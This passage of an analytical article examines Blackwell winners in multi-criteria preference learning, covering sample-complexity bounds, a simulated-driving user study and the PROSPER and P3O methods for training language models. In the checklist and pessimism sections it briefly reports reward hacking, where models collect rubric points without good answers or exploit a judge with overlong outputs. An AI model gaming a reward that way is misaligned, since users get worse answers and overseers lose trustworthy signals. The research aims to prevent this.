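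Studies with people are usually much smaller. If 50 people compare all ten pairs of five driving policies on five criteria, roughly as in Bhatia and colleagues' study, they give 2,500 answers. The square root of d²k/n is then about 0.22, even without the constants, which is too large for a useful guarantee when the minimum scores are around 0.3. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case and errors in different entries can partly cancel.

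The bound is weaker if distance means the sum of the shortfalls, because errors on all k criteria can add up to a total k times as large. Keeping the total at 0.1 then takes k² times as many comparisons, so with five criteria, 12,500 becomes 312,500. But a total of 0.1 is also a stricter standard, since it averages only 0.02 per criterion. Allowing a total of 0.5 brings the number back to 12,500.

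### Could another method need fewer comparisons?

For a target of at least 1/2 on every criterion, Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average error below a constant times √(d²k/n). This matches the plug-in estimator's bound except for the logarithm. The result requires at least four options, at least two criteria, and at least on the order of d⁴k comparisons.

The proof uses two situations that are hard to tell apart but need different lotteries. In both, four options form two pairs, and options from different pairs always tie. In the second pair, one option beats the other with probability 1/2 + γ on one criterion and 1/2 − γ on another. The two situations differ only in the first pair, where the options either tie or conflict in the same way, with γ/4 in place of γ. If they tie, a lottery that uses only the first pair meets the target. If they conflict, the best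 lottery gives the first pair 80% of the weight and the second pair 20%, and misses the target by γ/10.

A learner can tell these situations apart only by comparing the two options in the first pair on the two criteria where they might conflict. Random sampling rarely produces those comparisons when there are many options. With 20 options and five criteria, only 2 of the 950 combinations of a pair and a criterion are informative.

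With the constants in the proof, the condition on the number of comparisons restricts the lower bound to errors below about 1/(24d), or roughly 0.01 for four options. The bound shows that errors this small need about d²k/ε² comparisons, but it doesn't show that an error of 0.1 needs that many. Bhatia and colleagues say that relaxing the condition is an open problem. They also prove a similar lower bound for other targets with flat sides, as long as a conflict between two criteria can make the target harder to reach. That bound applies only once n passes a threshold that depends on the target.

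### Random pairs and multiple solutions

A reviewer also complained that Bhatia and colleagues don't justify drawing pairs and criteria uniformly at random. People who run a study can usually choose which pairs to show, as Bhatia and colleagues did when they asked each participant about every pair. Dividing the questions equally among pairs and criteria is at least as good as drawing them at random, because no pair gets too few answers by chance.

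Data collected for another purpose are more of a problem because the guarantee depends on the least accurate entry. If one pair has a tenth as many answers as the others, its error can be about three times as large. If nobody compared a pair, there is no guarantee. However, a lottery's scores depend only on contests that involve at least one option it uses, so missing data on a pair of options it doesn't use won't affect the estimate of its scores, though it could prevent us from finding a better lottery.

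When a low target has several Blackwell winners, as in the earlier driving example, the software may return any of them, and a small change in the data could move the answer from one end of the range to the other. The error bound still holds, because it concerns only the distance from the target. But anyone who uses the weights as shares of a budget should choose a tie-breaking rule before seeing the data.

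Multiple solutions can also make learning slower. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, study games with one payoff and two choices for each player. They show that about 1/ε samples can be enough to get within ε of the game's value if the solution is unique, but about 1/ε² are needed if it isn't. There seems to be no similar result for games with several criteria.

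### Choosing the next comparison

Bhatia and colleagues left open what happens when the learner can choose each comparison in light of earlier answers. Little later work deals with this question directly, though several papers solve related problems:

- Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, train a language model on new comparisons for each criterion and move its average rewards towards a target set. The gap from the best possible result shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. But they assume a Bradley-Terry model for each criterion, which rules out cycles, and their target applies to rewards instead of winning probabilities against an opponent.
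- Guan (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, proves that having more criteria need not slow a learner down. This learner sees numerical rewards, though, and only has to find a Pareto optimal option, which may do badly on some criteria.
- Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, choose which patient outcomes medical experts should compare. They pick the question that most reduces uncertainty about which treatment is best. In tests based on Parkinson's disease data with 13 outcomes, this led to better treatment choices than existing methods did with the same number of questions. But the method learns a single overall preference.

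Zhang and colleagues come closest, with a method that uses new responses to train a language model towards a variant of the Blackwell winner. Their guarantee is stated in rounds of training, so we can't use it to work out how many comparisons are necessary.

For minimum scores, however, known results imply that far fewer comparisons are enough. The linear program describes an ordinary zero-sum game in which the first player picks an option and the second picks both a rival option and a criterion. The first player's loss is the minimum score for that criterion minus the option's score against that rival. The minimax theorem applies because the second player chooses the rival and the criterion together.

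Two no-regret learners can therefore play this game against each other, as in sparring, with one comparison per round. One learner has d choices and the other has dk, so about dk/ε² comparisons are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. This fits a theorem by Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth, described in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013), that about m log(m)/ε² well-chosen queries are enough to approximately solve a zero-sum game where each player has m choices.

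The table shows the difference for five criteria and an error of 0.1, again without constants and logarithms:

| Options | Random comparisons (d²k/ε²) | Chosen comparisons (dk/ε²) |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| **20** | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| **100** | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |

This doesn't contradict Bhatia and colleagues' lower bound, which covers only random sampling, because the learners can concentrate on the rivals and criteria where the current lottery does worst. When there are only a few options, the constants could cancel much of the saving. The learners also need each answer before choosing the next question, which is easy when a language model is the judge but awkward when 50 people are filling in a survey at the same time.

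## Did people prefer a Blackwell winner when they were shown one?

Bhatia and colleagues showed two Blackwell winners to 41 people in a study of simulated driving. One beat the von Neumann winner with 66% of the votes, and the other lost to it with 29%. People don't seem to have judged a Blackwell winner in any other study. The published results suggest that the first Blackwell winner didn't win for the reason the theory gives.

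### Five driving policies

The study used a simulated car on three short roads. One was empty, one had cones on it, and one had other cars. The researchers gave the car five policies, whose letters have nothing to do with options A, B and C in the running example:

| Policy | How it drives |
|---|---|
| **A** | Slowly, in the right-hand lane |
| **B** | As fast as possible, in the left-hand lane |
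| **C** | Conservatively, avoiding collisions |
| **D** | Towards other cars and obstacles |
| **E** | In the centre lane, moving ahead of other cars when it can |

In the first phase, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared all ten pairs. They watched animations of the road from above and said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. Their overall preference was the car they said they would choose to take them to their destination.

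Policy C beat every other policy overall, with 75% against A, 70% against B, 57% against D and 61% against E. It is therefore both the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner.

Bhatia and colleagues also combined the five criteria using nine sets of weights, and C won under all of them. One set came from participants' ratings of each criterion's importance, which were almost equal. Two came from fitting the criteria to the overall answers, and the researchers fixed the other six in advance.

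But the preset weights covered a fairly narrow range, since none gave quickness more than 30%. Suppose quickness had 35% and the other criteria split the rest equally. Based on the published shares, B would then beat C, C would beat E, and E would beat B. The weighted winner would be a mixture that picks B more than 80% of the time.

### One mixture won and the other lost

Before collecting any data, Bhatia and colleagues chose two target sets, S1 and S2. Both set a minimum score for each criterion:

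| Criterion | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Less aggressive** | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **More predictable** | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Quicker** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **More conservative** | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Lower collision risk** | 0.40 | 0.25 |

S2 also requires the scores for aggressiveness and collision risk to add up to at least 0.90. The researchers measured distance by the largest shortfall and calculated one Blackwell winner for each target, R1 for S1 and R2 for S2:

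| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 9% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 31% |
| **R2** | 1% | 1% | 31% | 2% | 65% |

A car using one of these mixtures drew a new policy every 18 time steps, which is three times as far as each policy plans ahead. The researchers recorded five runs of each mixture on each road. In the second phase, 41 people compared both mixtures with all five original policies. The table shows the share who preferred the mixture overall:

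| | against A | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 66% | 76% | 29% | 59% | 39% |
| **R2** | 66% | 73% | 66% | 56% | 51% |

R2 beat C by 27 votes to 14 and also beat the other four policies, though it won against E by a single vote. R1 lost to both C and E.

### Solving S2 by hand

We can work out from the published shares why R2 consists mostly of E and C. No single policy meets S2. C is too slow, because only 11% of people thought it quicker than B and the target requires 25%. E comes close, but it scores 0.43 against C on both aggressiveness and collision risk, a total of 0.86, which is less than 0.90. A and D are also too slow against B, and B is too aggressive.

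Now suppose a mixture picks C with probability c and E the rest of the time. Only two requirements limit c:

- Quickness against B: 0.11c + 0.32(1 − c) ≥ 0.25, so c can be at most 1/3.
- Aggressiveness plus collision risk against C: 1.00c + 0.86(1 − c) ≥ 0.90, so c must be at least 2/7.

Any mixture of C and E that is 29% to 33% C therefore meets the target. R2 is close to such a mixture, with 4% spread over the other policies.

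The need for a mixture depends on very few answers. If all 50 people had answered every question, each share would be a multiple of 2%, but many aren't. All the shares fit 44 answers per question, so some answers are probably missing from the table. On that assumption, E got 38 of the 88 answers that compared it with C on aggressiveness and collision risk. If E had got two more, it would have met S2 alone, and no mixture would have been needed.

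### R1 was one of many solutions

S1 doesn't require a mixture. Policy E's lowest scores on the five criteria, in table order, are 0.43, 0.41, 0.32, 0.41 and 0.43, all above the minimum. E is therefore also a Blackwell winner for S1, and 61% of people preferred it to R1.

R1's defeat is weak evidence against the target itself. Many lotteries met S1, and the software happened to return one that gives a 15% chance to D, the policy that drives towards obstacles. The tie-breaking rule described earlier, which picks the highest total score, would have given a mixture of about 57% C and 43% E, but nobody has tested whether people would like that mixture.

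### Does linearity hold for each criterion?

Under the linearity assumption, no mixture can beat C overall, because C beats every other policy. R2 should get half the votes against C when it is using C and 39% when it is using E. With the small contributions from the other policies, its predicted share is 42%, but R2 got 66%.

The published table also lets us check linearity within each criterion, which Bhatia and colleagues still assume. The predictions below are calculated from the first-phase shares and don't appear in their paper. Each figure is the mixture's share against C:

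| | R2 predicted | R2 observed | R1 predicted | R1 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 42% | 66% | 40% | 29% |
| **Less aggressive** | 45% | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| **More predictable** | 44% | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| **Quicker** | 43% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| **More conservative** | 44% | 71% | 44% | 20% |
| **Lower collision risk** | 45% | 59% | 44% | 32% |

With so few answers, chance could easily account for a gap of 15 to 18 percentage points, but several gaps are larger. For R2, the prediction is off by 27 points for conservativeness and 24 points for the overall preference, so the method keeps an assumption that fails about as badly here as the one it drops.

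Different people took part in the two phases, which could also have affected the results. The researchers tried to limit this by recruiting only in the United States and starting both phases at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. A general change in opinion about C wouldn't explain why, on every criterion except quickness, C did worse than predicted against R2 but better than predicted against R1, since the same 41 people judged both comparisons.

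The failure matters because a Blackwell winner's guarantee is calculated from those predictions. R1 should have met S1 against every opponent. But in the second phase, it scored only 0.20 on conservativeness against C, where S1 requires 0.30, and it also fell short on aggressiveness and collision risk. R2 came much closer, missing S2 only on quickness against B, where one more vote would have been enough.

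People also don't always seem to judge a mixture by averaging its parts when they choose between gambles. In *Revealing a preference for mixtures* (Feldman and Rehbeck, 2022), many participants preferred mixtures of lotteries in ways that expected utility theory rules out. In that theory, the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, so a mixture can never be better than both of its parts. But choosing between gambles is quite different from judging a car that changes its driving style during a trip.

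### Why did R2 beat C?

R2 and C don't fit Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of the comfort and speed example, which is that each policy does badly on one criterion and the mixture does badly on neither. In the first phase, between 57% and 61% of people preferred C to E on each of the five criteria, including quickness. R2 is mostly E, so it should lose to C on all five, as the predictions in the table show. If people care only about these criteria, and a better score never counts against a policy, they should also prefer C overall.

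R2's only expected advantage over C was that it would lose less badly to B on quickness, so the theory gave no reason to expect R2 to beat C in a direct comparison.

R2 won because people thought it better than C on four of the five criteria. Its average score against C across the five criteria was 60%, so we don't need an unusual way of combining them to explain the result. Across all 20 published pairs, the simple average gives the same winner as the overall question in 17, and in the other three either the average or the overall vote is an exact tie.

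*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with speech. Twenty listeners compared pairs of recordings on five criteria, such as emotion, timing and pronunciation, and also chose the better recording overall. Counting the votes on the five criteria equally was enough to predict the overall choice 93% of the time.

In the driving data, averaging over criteria works well but averaging over the policies in a mixture works badly, which is the opposite of the situation the method was designed for. These figures are shares of a group of participants, so individuals may still have combined the criteria in more complicated ways.

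One possible explanation is that people saw the mixture as a driving style of its own. A car that usually keeps to the centre lane and sometimes drives more cautiously may look sensible, while one that switches among five styles may look erratic. If so, it would be safer to treat a few promising mixtures as extra options and have people compare them directly, as Bhatia and colleagues did in their second phase. The mixtures' scores would then come from people's judgments of the whole ride.

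### How strong is the evidence for R2?

If people had no preference between R2 and C, at least 27 of 41 would still choose R2 about 3% of the time (one-sided p = 0.0298). This meets the usual 5% standard, but if one of those 27 people had chosen C instead, p would have been 0.059.

The test also doesn't account for there being two mixtures, either of which could have won. The simplest correction doubles p to about 0.06, and so does using a two-sided test. The same one-sided test gives stronger evidence that people prefer C to R1 (p = 0.006).

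Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the result supports both of their hypotheses. The first was that some target set produces a Blackwell winner that people prefer to the von Neumann winner. This is a weak claim, because different targets select different lotteries, so it is nearly the same as claiming that people prefer some mixture to C. The second was that Blackwell winners for targets fixed in advance do better than weighted combinations of the criteria, but only one of the two Blackwell winners did.

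The p-value also treats the 41 answers as independent, although everyone judged R2 from the same small set of recordings. The two longer roads took 80 time steps each, so each run contained only five draws. If those draws happened to produce unusually good driving, they could have influenced many participants at once. Fixing this would have required more recordings rather than more participants.

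The reviewers of Bhatia and colleagues' paper also objected that the study was too small and too narrow to show how people would choose in other areas, and that the questions were complicated. One pointed out that the method's success depended on the target set, since S2 produced a winner and S1 didn't. The question of who should choose the target, discussed later, therefore matters in practice.

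Another reviewer objected that several criteria were closely related, such as being less aggressive and having a lower risk of collision. The data support this, since C beat B with a share of 68% to 70% on every criterion except quickness. For this pair, the five criteria measured little more than how calm and how fast the driving was. The reviewer suggested more varied criteria, such as the colour, size, power and energy use of a car someone might buy.

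Bhatia and colleagues replied that they knew of no existing benchmark for this problem and that their study was a first step. They also argued that the study was complex enough to capture varied behaviour, including a cycle on conservativeness. The table does show that cycle, but the margins are so small that it may well be due to chance. A beat D, D beat C and C beat A with about 25, 23 and 24 of 44 answers, where 22 would have been a tie.

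The participants only watched the car from above, so it is also unclear how people would feel inside it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), people drove in a simulator and later experienced several driving styles as passengers. They typically preferred a more defensive style than their own. This shows that people's preferences can depend on their role in the car, though not whether passengers would dislike a mixture of styles. A sudden change of style might bother a passenger more than someone watching an animation.

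Later work hasn't settled these questions. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of the Blackwell winner in 2026, but they used language models as judges instead of people.

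## Can a language model be trained towards a Blackwell winner?

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained two small language models towards a modified Blackwell winner, which they call the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. Both models scored higher on tests judged by another language model. The training method, PROSPER, fixes the target set and discourages the opponent from moving far from the reference policy. The results suggest that judging each criterion separately can help, but they don't show whether training on the worst criterion helps.

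### Why a model can't just play itself

With one criterion, a model can learn by playing against a copy of itself, because both players face the same problem. With several criteria, their problems differ, because the opponent can win on the model's weakest criterion alone. In the example of the comfortable and fast driving policies, with a target of at least 1/2 on both criteria, the Blackwell winner is an equal mix of the two policies, but the worst opponents for that mix always pick a single policy.

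Self-play also fails to reveal a bad policy. A model that always picks the comfortable policy scores 1/2 on both criteria against a copy of itself, so it seems to meet the target, even though the fast policy would beat it every time on speed.

To avoid training a second model as the opponent, Zhang and colleagues simplify the problem until only one model needs training.

### Removing the opponent

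They start with a target that sets the same minimum, of 1/2 or more, on every criterion. As we saw, the Blackwell winner is then the policy with the highest guaranteed score on its worst criterion. The lowest score equals the smallest weighted average of the scores over all choices of weights, so we can think of the opponent as choosing both a rival policy and a set of weights.

The opponent then pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy μ. Write P_j(π,π′) for the model's score on criterion j against an opponent π′, and τ for the strength of the penalty. The model π tries to maximise

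min over j and π′ of [P_j(π,π′) + τ KL(π′,μ)].

The penalty here applies only to the opponent, whereas in Nash-MD it applies to both players. If the reference gives every response the same probability, the penalty shrinks as the opponent spreads its choices more evenly. A more even spread has higher entropy, which fits the name of the solution.

With this penalty, a formula gives the best opponent for each criterion:

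π′(y′) = μ(y′) e^(−P_j(π,y′)/τ) / Z_j.

The opponent is the reference with extra weight on responses that the model has trouble beating. Z_j makes the probabilities add up to 1. Against this opponent, the model's value on criterion j is V_j(π) = −τ ln Z_j. Training can therefore draw responses from the reference and reweight them, without a second network.

The weights on the criteria also disappear. Against any given opponent, the weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest score, so the worst case is always a single criterion. (In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the value is concave in the weights, so its minimum is at a corner.) Checklists are usually short, so training can calculate V_j for every item and take the lowest. It does this separately for each prompt, so the worst item might be accuracy for one prompt and tone for another.

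The lowest V_j is concave in the model's probabilities, so the problem has no false peaks for training to get stuck on, at least if we could adjust each probability directly. The slope for a response z is g(z), its score against the opponent on the worst criterion. As in REBEL, training then fits the new model by regression so that

ln(π_new(z)/π(z)) − ln(π_new(z′)/π(z′)) = η(g(z) − g(z′)),

where η is the step size, z comes from the current model and z′ from the reference.

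### One step with numbers

Suppose the reference picks each driving policy half the time and the current model picks the comfortable one 75% of the time. Let τ be 0.25 and η be 1.

1. On speed, the model scores 0.625 against the comfortable policy and 0.125 against the fast one. The best opponent on this criterion picks the fast policy 88% of the time.
2. The model's value is 0.27 on speed and 0.52 on comfort, so speed is the worst criterion.
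3. Against this opponent, the fast policy scores 0.56 on speed and the comfortable policy scores 0.06.
4. The difference is 0.5, so the fast policy becomes e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely relative to the comfortable one. The comfortable policy's share falls from 75% to 65%.

A second step brings the share to 52%, close to the ideal 50%. The third overshoots to 40%, which makes comfort the worst criterion, and the fourth returns the share to 52%. From then on it alternates between 40% and 52%. Smaller steps would keep it closer to 50%.

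### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds of training, at least one of the resulting policies has a value that falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε). Here ε is the regression's mean squared error, and C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy makes any response more likely than the reference does.

For long texts, C can be very large. If the ideal policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, C is about 14,000, so the regression has to be extremely accurate. In practice, ε also has to include sampling error, because training estimates the slopes from a few responses.

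The first term has a hidden factor that grows with the length of the responses. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the proof needs more than four million rounds to bring this term down to 0.1, and the experiment ran only two. The proof also assumes that training starts from a policy that gives every response the same probability, but PROSPER starts from the reference. Fixing this mismatch is easy and would probably greatly reduce the number of rounds needed, but two rounds would still guarantee very little. The case for PROSPER therefore depends on how well the trained models perform.

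### The experiment

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on WildChecklists, a collection of user prompts with checklists written by a much larger Qwen model. As in their test for cycles, Qwen3-14B compared pairs of responses on each checklist item.

The judge graded each comparison from 0, if the first response was much worse, to 4, if it was much better. The researchers averaged ten grades, half of them with the responses in reverse order, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The entries in these preference matrices therefore partly reflect how much better a response is, so they are not quite winning probabilities. For example, a response judged somewhat better every time gets 0.75 instead of 1.

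For each model, the judging took about 800 GPU-hours per round, compared with fewer than 60 for writing the responses and training.

Zhang and colleagues mainly compared PROSPER with RLCF, which Viswanathan and others published in 2025. RLCF scores each response separately on every checklist item and combines the scores using weights chosen by a language model. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. In one, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole checklist. In the other, the opponent is always the reference policy.

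OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged the answers on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, and on AlpacaEval. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 | 71.16 |
| **RLCF, retrained** | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 | 67.83 |
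| **RLCF, original release** | 42.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 28.08 | 67.83 |
| **PROSPER, single verdict** | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 | 69.87 |
| **PROSPER, fixed opponent** | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 | 73.75 |
| **PROSPER** | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 | 69.50 |

PROSPER improved the starting model by 6.8 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 1.9 points after the correction for style. Much of that gain may therefore come from how the answers look. Zhang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard to decide how many response pairs to keep for training, so it is a less independent test. The gain on AlpacaEval is more convincing, since 12 of the 18 points remain after the correction for length.

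PROSPER beats both versions of RLCF, though the size of its lead depends on which one we use. Zhang and colleagues describe their retrained version as comparable to the original release, but the original scores almost 11 points higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

The single-verdict version has only one criterion, so it doesn't use the Blackwell part of the method. At 7 billion parameters, it did as well as PROSPER on AlpacaEval, and slightly better after the correction for length, but it was five points behind on Arena-Hard. At 3 billion parameters, PROSPER scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and the single-verdict version scored 24.7. After the correction, the scores were 20.9 and 7.4. Smaller models may benefit more from item-by-item feedback, but Zhang and colleagues list only one random seed, so an unlucky run could also explain the gap.

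Adapting the opponent made less difference. PROSPER beat the fixed-opponent version by 0.6 to 4.2 points on the larger model's four chat scores, and by about one point on each of the smaller model's scores.

On IFEval, the test with checkable instructions, PROSPER lowered the larger model's score from 71.16 to 69.50, while the fixed-opponent version raised it to 73.75. With the smaller model, PROSPER lost less than the fixed-opponent version did, so PROSPER's tougher opponent doesn't clearly explain the larger model's drop. Scores on two knowledge tests hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score fell from 68.4 to 66.0 with PROSPER and by similar amounts with the other methods.

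No comparison in the experiment isolates the effect of training on the worst item. RLCF averages over items, but it also differs from PROSPER by rating responses one at a time instead of in pairs. A better test would keep PROSPER's pairwise verdicts on each item but use the average across items instead of the lowest value.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report how the models did on their worst checklist items. In a direct comparison on 500 new prompts, Qwen3-14B preferred PROSPER's answers to the starting model's about three-quarters of the time, and to RLCF's about two-thirds of the time. These figures average all the items on each checklist, so a model could have raised them without getting better at its weakest item.

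### Is the worst item the right one to train on?

A weighted average lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others, which is a problem when a low score is on a critical criterion. Suppose a checklist for a medical question gives 40% of the weight to a warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 20% to each of three easy items. A response that leaves out the warning can still get 60%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect points without giving a good answer. Training on the item where the response scores lowest removes this incentive.

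But the worst item may be trivial. If a user asks for an accurate and funny answer, and the model's jokes are weaker than its facts, PROSPER will train the model to improve its jokes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some items as essential. A response gets no reward if it fails any of them or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, its reward is a weighted average over all the items. This puts important items first, but someone has to decide which ones are essential. A response that fails one essential item gets the same zero as a response that fails five, so the reward gives a weak model little guidance.

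The lowest score also depends on how decisively the judge grades each item. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the average gap between a judge's scores for responses that met a requirement and for those that didn't varied a lot from one requirement to another. This could be a problem for PROSPER, because an item that the judge scores near 0.5 whether or not the response meets it will rarely have the lowest score, even if the model often fails it.

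Rescaling the scores to make the gaps equal didn't work for averages. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of response groups that one judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise. They got better rankings by limiting how much any one item could contribute. They didn't test methods that use the lowest score, where noise could do more harm because a single bad measurement can determine which item the model trains on.

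### How much of the Blackwell winner is left?

A Blackwell winner can be defined for any target set, but PROSPER only allows the same minimum for every criterion. It couldn't have used either target set from the driving study, because both S1 and S2 set minimums below 1/2, S1 had different minimums for different criteria, and S2 also required a total for two of the criteria.

The derivation could allow a different minimum for each criterion. Training would subtract each criterion's minimum from its value before choosing the lowest result, and the other steps would stay the same. Adding the average of the two scores as an extra criterion could handle a required total. Zhang and colleagues don't test either extension.

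The penalty on the opponent changes the solution more. Suppose the reference picks the comfortable driving policy 90% of the time. The table shows the policy that PROSPER would aim for, and the lowest score that this policy guarantees against an opponent who doesn't pay the penalty:

| Penalty τ | Chance of the comfortable policy | Lowest guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 0.25 |
| **0.05** | 61% | 0.20 |
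| **0.25** | 85% | 0.07 |
| **Very large** | 90% | 0.05 |

With no penalty, we get the Blackwell winner. With a very large penalty, the opponent always uses the reference policy, and the model's best choice is to copy that policy. Even a moderate penalty removes most of the protection against the fast policy, because the reference policy rarely chooses the fast one.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the strength of their penalty, so we can't tell how close their solution was to a Blackwell winner. They also estimated the opponent from only two reference responses at a time, so a strong answer that the reference rarely produces would almost never count against the model. This may be sensible for improving on an existing model, but it is a much weaker guarantee than doing well against every alternative.

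### Guarding against an unreliable judge

PROSPER treats the judge's verdicts as correct. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game for cases where the preferences are uncertain. The model has to do well under the least favourable of all the preference functions that fit one set of human comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Zhang and colleagues describe this work as training against multiple judges, but the judges are these preference functions, not separate people or models.

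This kind of caution can backfire by making a policy choose a response that nobody has evaluated. Suppose the data show that people always prefer response X to response Y, but nobody has compared either with Z. If the opponent may use any response, the most cautious policy picks X and Z half the time each, because Z might always beat X or always lose to it. These two possibilities conflict just as comfort and speed do in the driving example, and an equal mix again guarantees a score of 1/4.

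Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well. The cautious policy then always picks X. They prove that their solution wins nearly half the time or more against any policy that the data cover well, as long as the plausible preference functions mostly agree on the data.

The practical method, P3O, begins with the same formula for a penalised opponent. It then replaces the resulting objective with an upper bound that is easier to calculate, and uses a running average of the model's earlier versions as the opponent. It also trains the preference model to keep its predictions close to the original ones while giving the current policy low scores. Two networks therefore still train against each other, and improving the upper bound doesn't always improve the original objective. PROSPER avoids both problems because it has a short list of criteria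 and can check each one.

In tests on summaries, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, P3O won 63% of comparisons against an ordinary RLHF method and 66% against Nash-EMA, a method by Munos and colleagues that also learns from a preference model but without the added caution. In tests of helpfulness, Nash-EMA beat P3O 67% of the time, but its answers were 40% to 50% longer. P3O did better when Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value brevity as well as helpfulness.

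The model trained with ordinary RLHF wrote overlong summaries even though it stayed closer to the reference policy, in KL distance, than the P3O model did. A model can therefore exploit its judge while staying close to the reference. PROSPER's definition doesn't require the trained model to stay close, since the penalty for moving away from the reference applies only to the opponent.

Zhang and colleagues describe their fixed-opponent version as similar to P3O, but it doesn't train the preference model to be pessimistic or use a running average of earlier policies, so its results don't show whether PROSPER is better than P3O. The two ideas could also be combined by training the model on its worst criterion under the least favourable plausible judge.

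### Later work

No later method seems to train a language model towards a Blackwell winner. The closest is probably the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trains one model to follow different weightings of several criteria and uses an adversary to choose the weightings. The paper includes a proof that training for the best average result can neglect a difficult group of weightings if that group makes up less than half of the total. Training for the worst case avoids this. But the method gives each response a numerical reward on each criterion, so it can't represent a cycle within a criterion.

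People have had almost no part in testing PROSPER. Language models wrote the checklists and judged both the training responses and the chat benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-14B as a judge partly because its verdicts agreed relatively well with their own, but they didn't ask anyone to compare the trained models' answers.

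## Who decides what the target set is?

A Blackwell winner depends on a target set that someone has to choose. Reviewers objected mainly to this when Bhatia and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2020. One reviewer called the target ad hoc. Another wrote that the solution was "critically dependent" on it, but that the paper gave no advice on choosing it. A third wondered whether the target could come from the users.

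Bhatia and colleagues end their paper by asking whether anyone can automate the choice of target set. In their reply to the reviewers, they accepted that for now the designer has to make it. They argued that this suits fields such as medical diagnosis, where experts already have to judge such trade-offs. They also noted that Pareto optimality alone doesn't settle the choice. The reviewer who had called the method ad hoc was still unconvinced, because there was no general guidance on how to choose.

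### How much the target changes the result

In the earlier driving example, the comfortable and fast policies are each certain to win on one criterion. If the minimums t₁ for comfort and t₂ for speed add up to 1/2, the only lottery that meets both picks the comfortable policy with probability 2t₁. Changing the minimums from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.40 and 0.10 therefore raises that probability from 50% to 80%.

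In this example, people's comparisons determine only the sum of the guaranteed scores, which is 1/2, and the choice of target determines how that sum is divided. Someone who had already seen the comparisons could therefore justify any lottery by choosing the matching target. This is a good reason to fix the target before collecting data, as Bhatia and colleagues did in the driving study. Only one of their two targets produced a mixture that beat the von Neumann winner.

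When the minimums are chosen early, nobody yet knows which are achievable, but the designer may not need to know. If t₁ and t₂ add up to more than 1/2 and distance means the largest shortfall, the Blackwell winner picks the comfortable policy with probability 1/2 + t₁ − t₂, provided this is between 0 and 1. The mix depends only on the difference between the minimums, so 0.70 and 0.40 produce the same 80-20 mix as 0.40 and 0.10. A designer can therefore set both minimums too high on purpose and decide only how much more to demand on one criterion than on the other.

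When the conflict is milder, changing the target can change the lottery a lot and the scores only a little. In the earlier example, the comfortable policy wins 90% of comparisons on comfort and the fast one wins 60% on speed. Lowering the speed minimum from 0.50 to 0.40 raises the comfortable policy's share of the lottery from 80% to 100%. The guaranteed comfort score rises from 0.42 to 0.50, and the guaranteed speed score falls from 0.42 to 0.40.

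### Other ways to state the same judgement

The most familiar alternative, giving each criterion a weight, is a special case of a target set. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the result can be even more sensitive to them, since a tiny change near equal weights can switch the winner from one driving policy to the other.

Weights are also hard to interpret. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. A minimum of 0.4 on speed is clearer because it means winning at least 40% of comparisons on speed against any alternative.

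Agnihotri and colleagues train a language model to do as well as possible on a main objective while keeping its winning probability on each of the others above a minimum. All comparisons are with one fixed policy. The minimums are strict, so the model must meet them even if it does worse on the main objective. If the minimums conflict, the problem has no solution, though a Blackwell winner would still exist.

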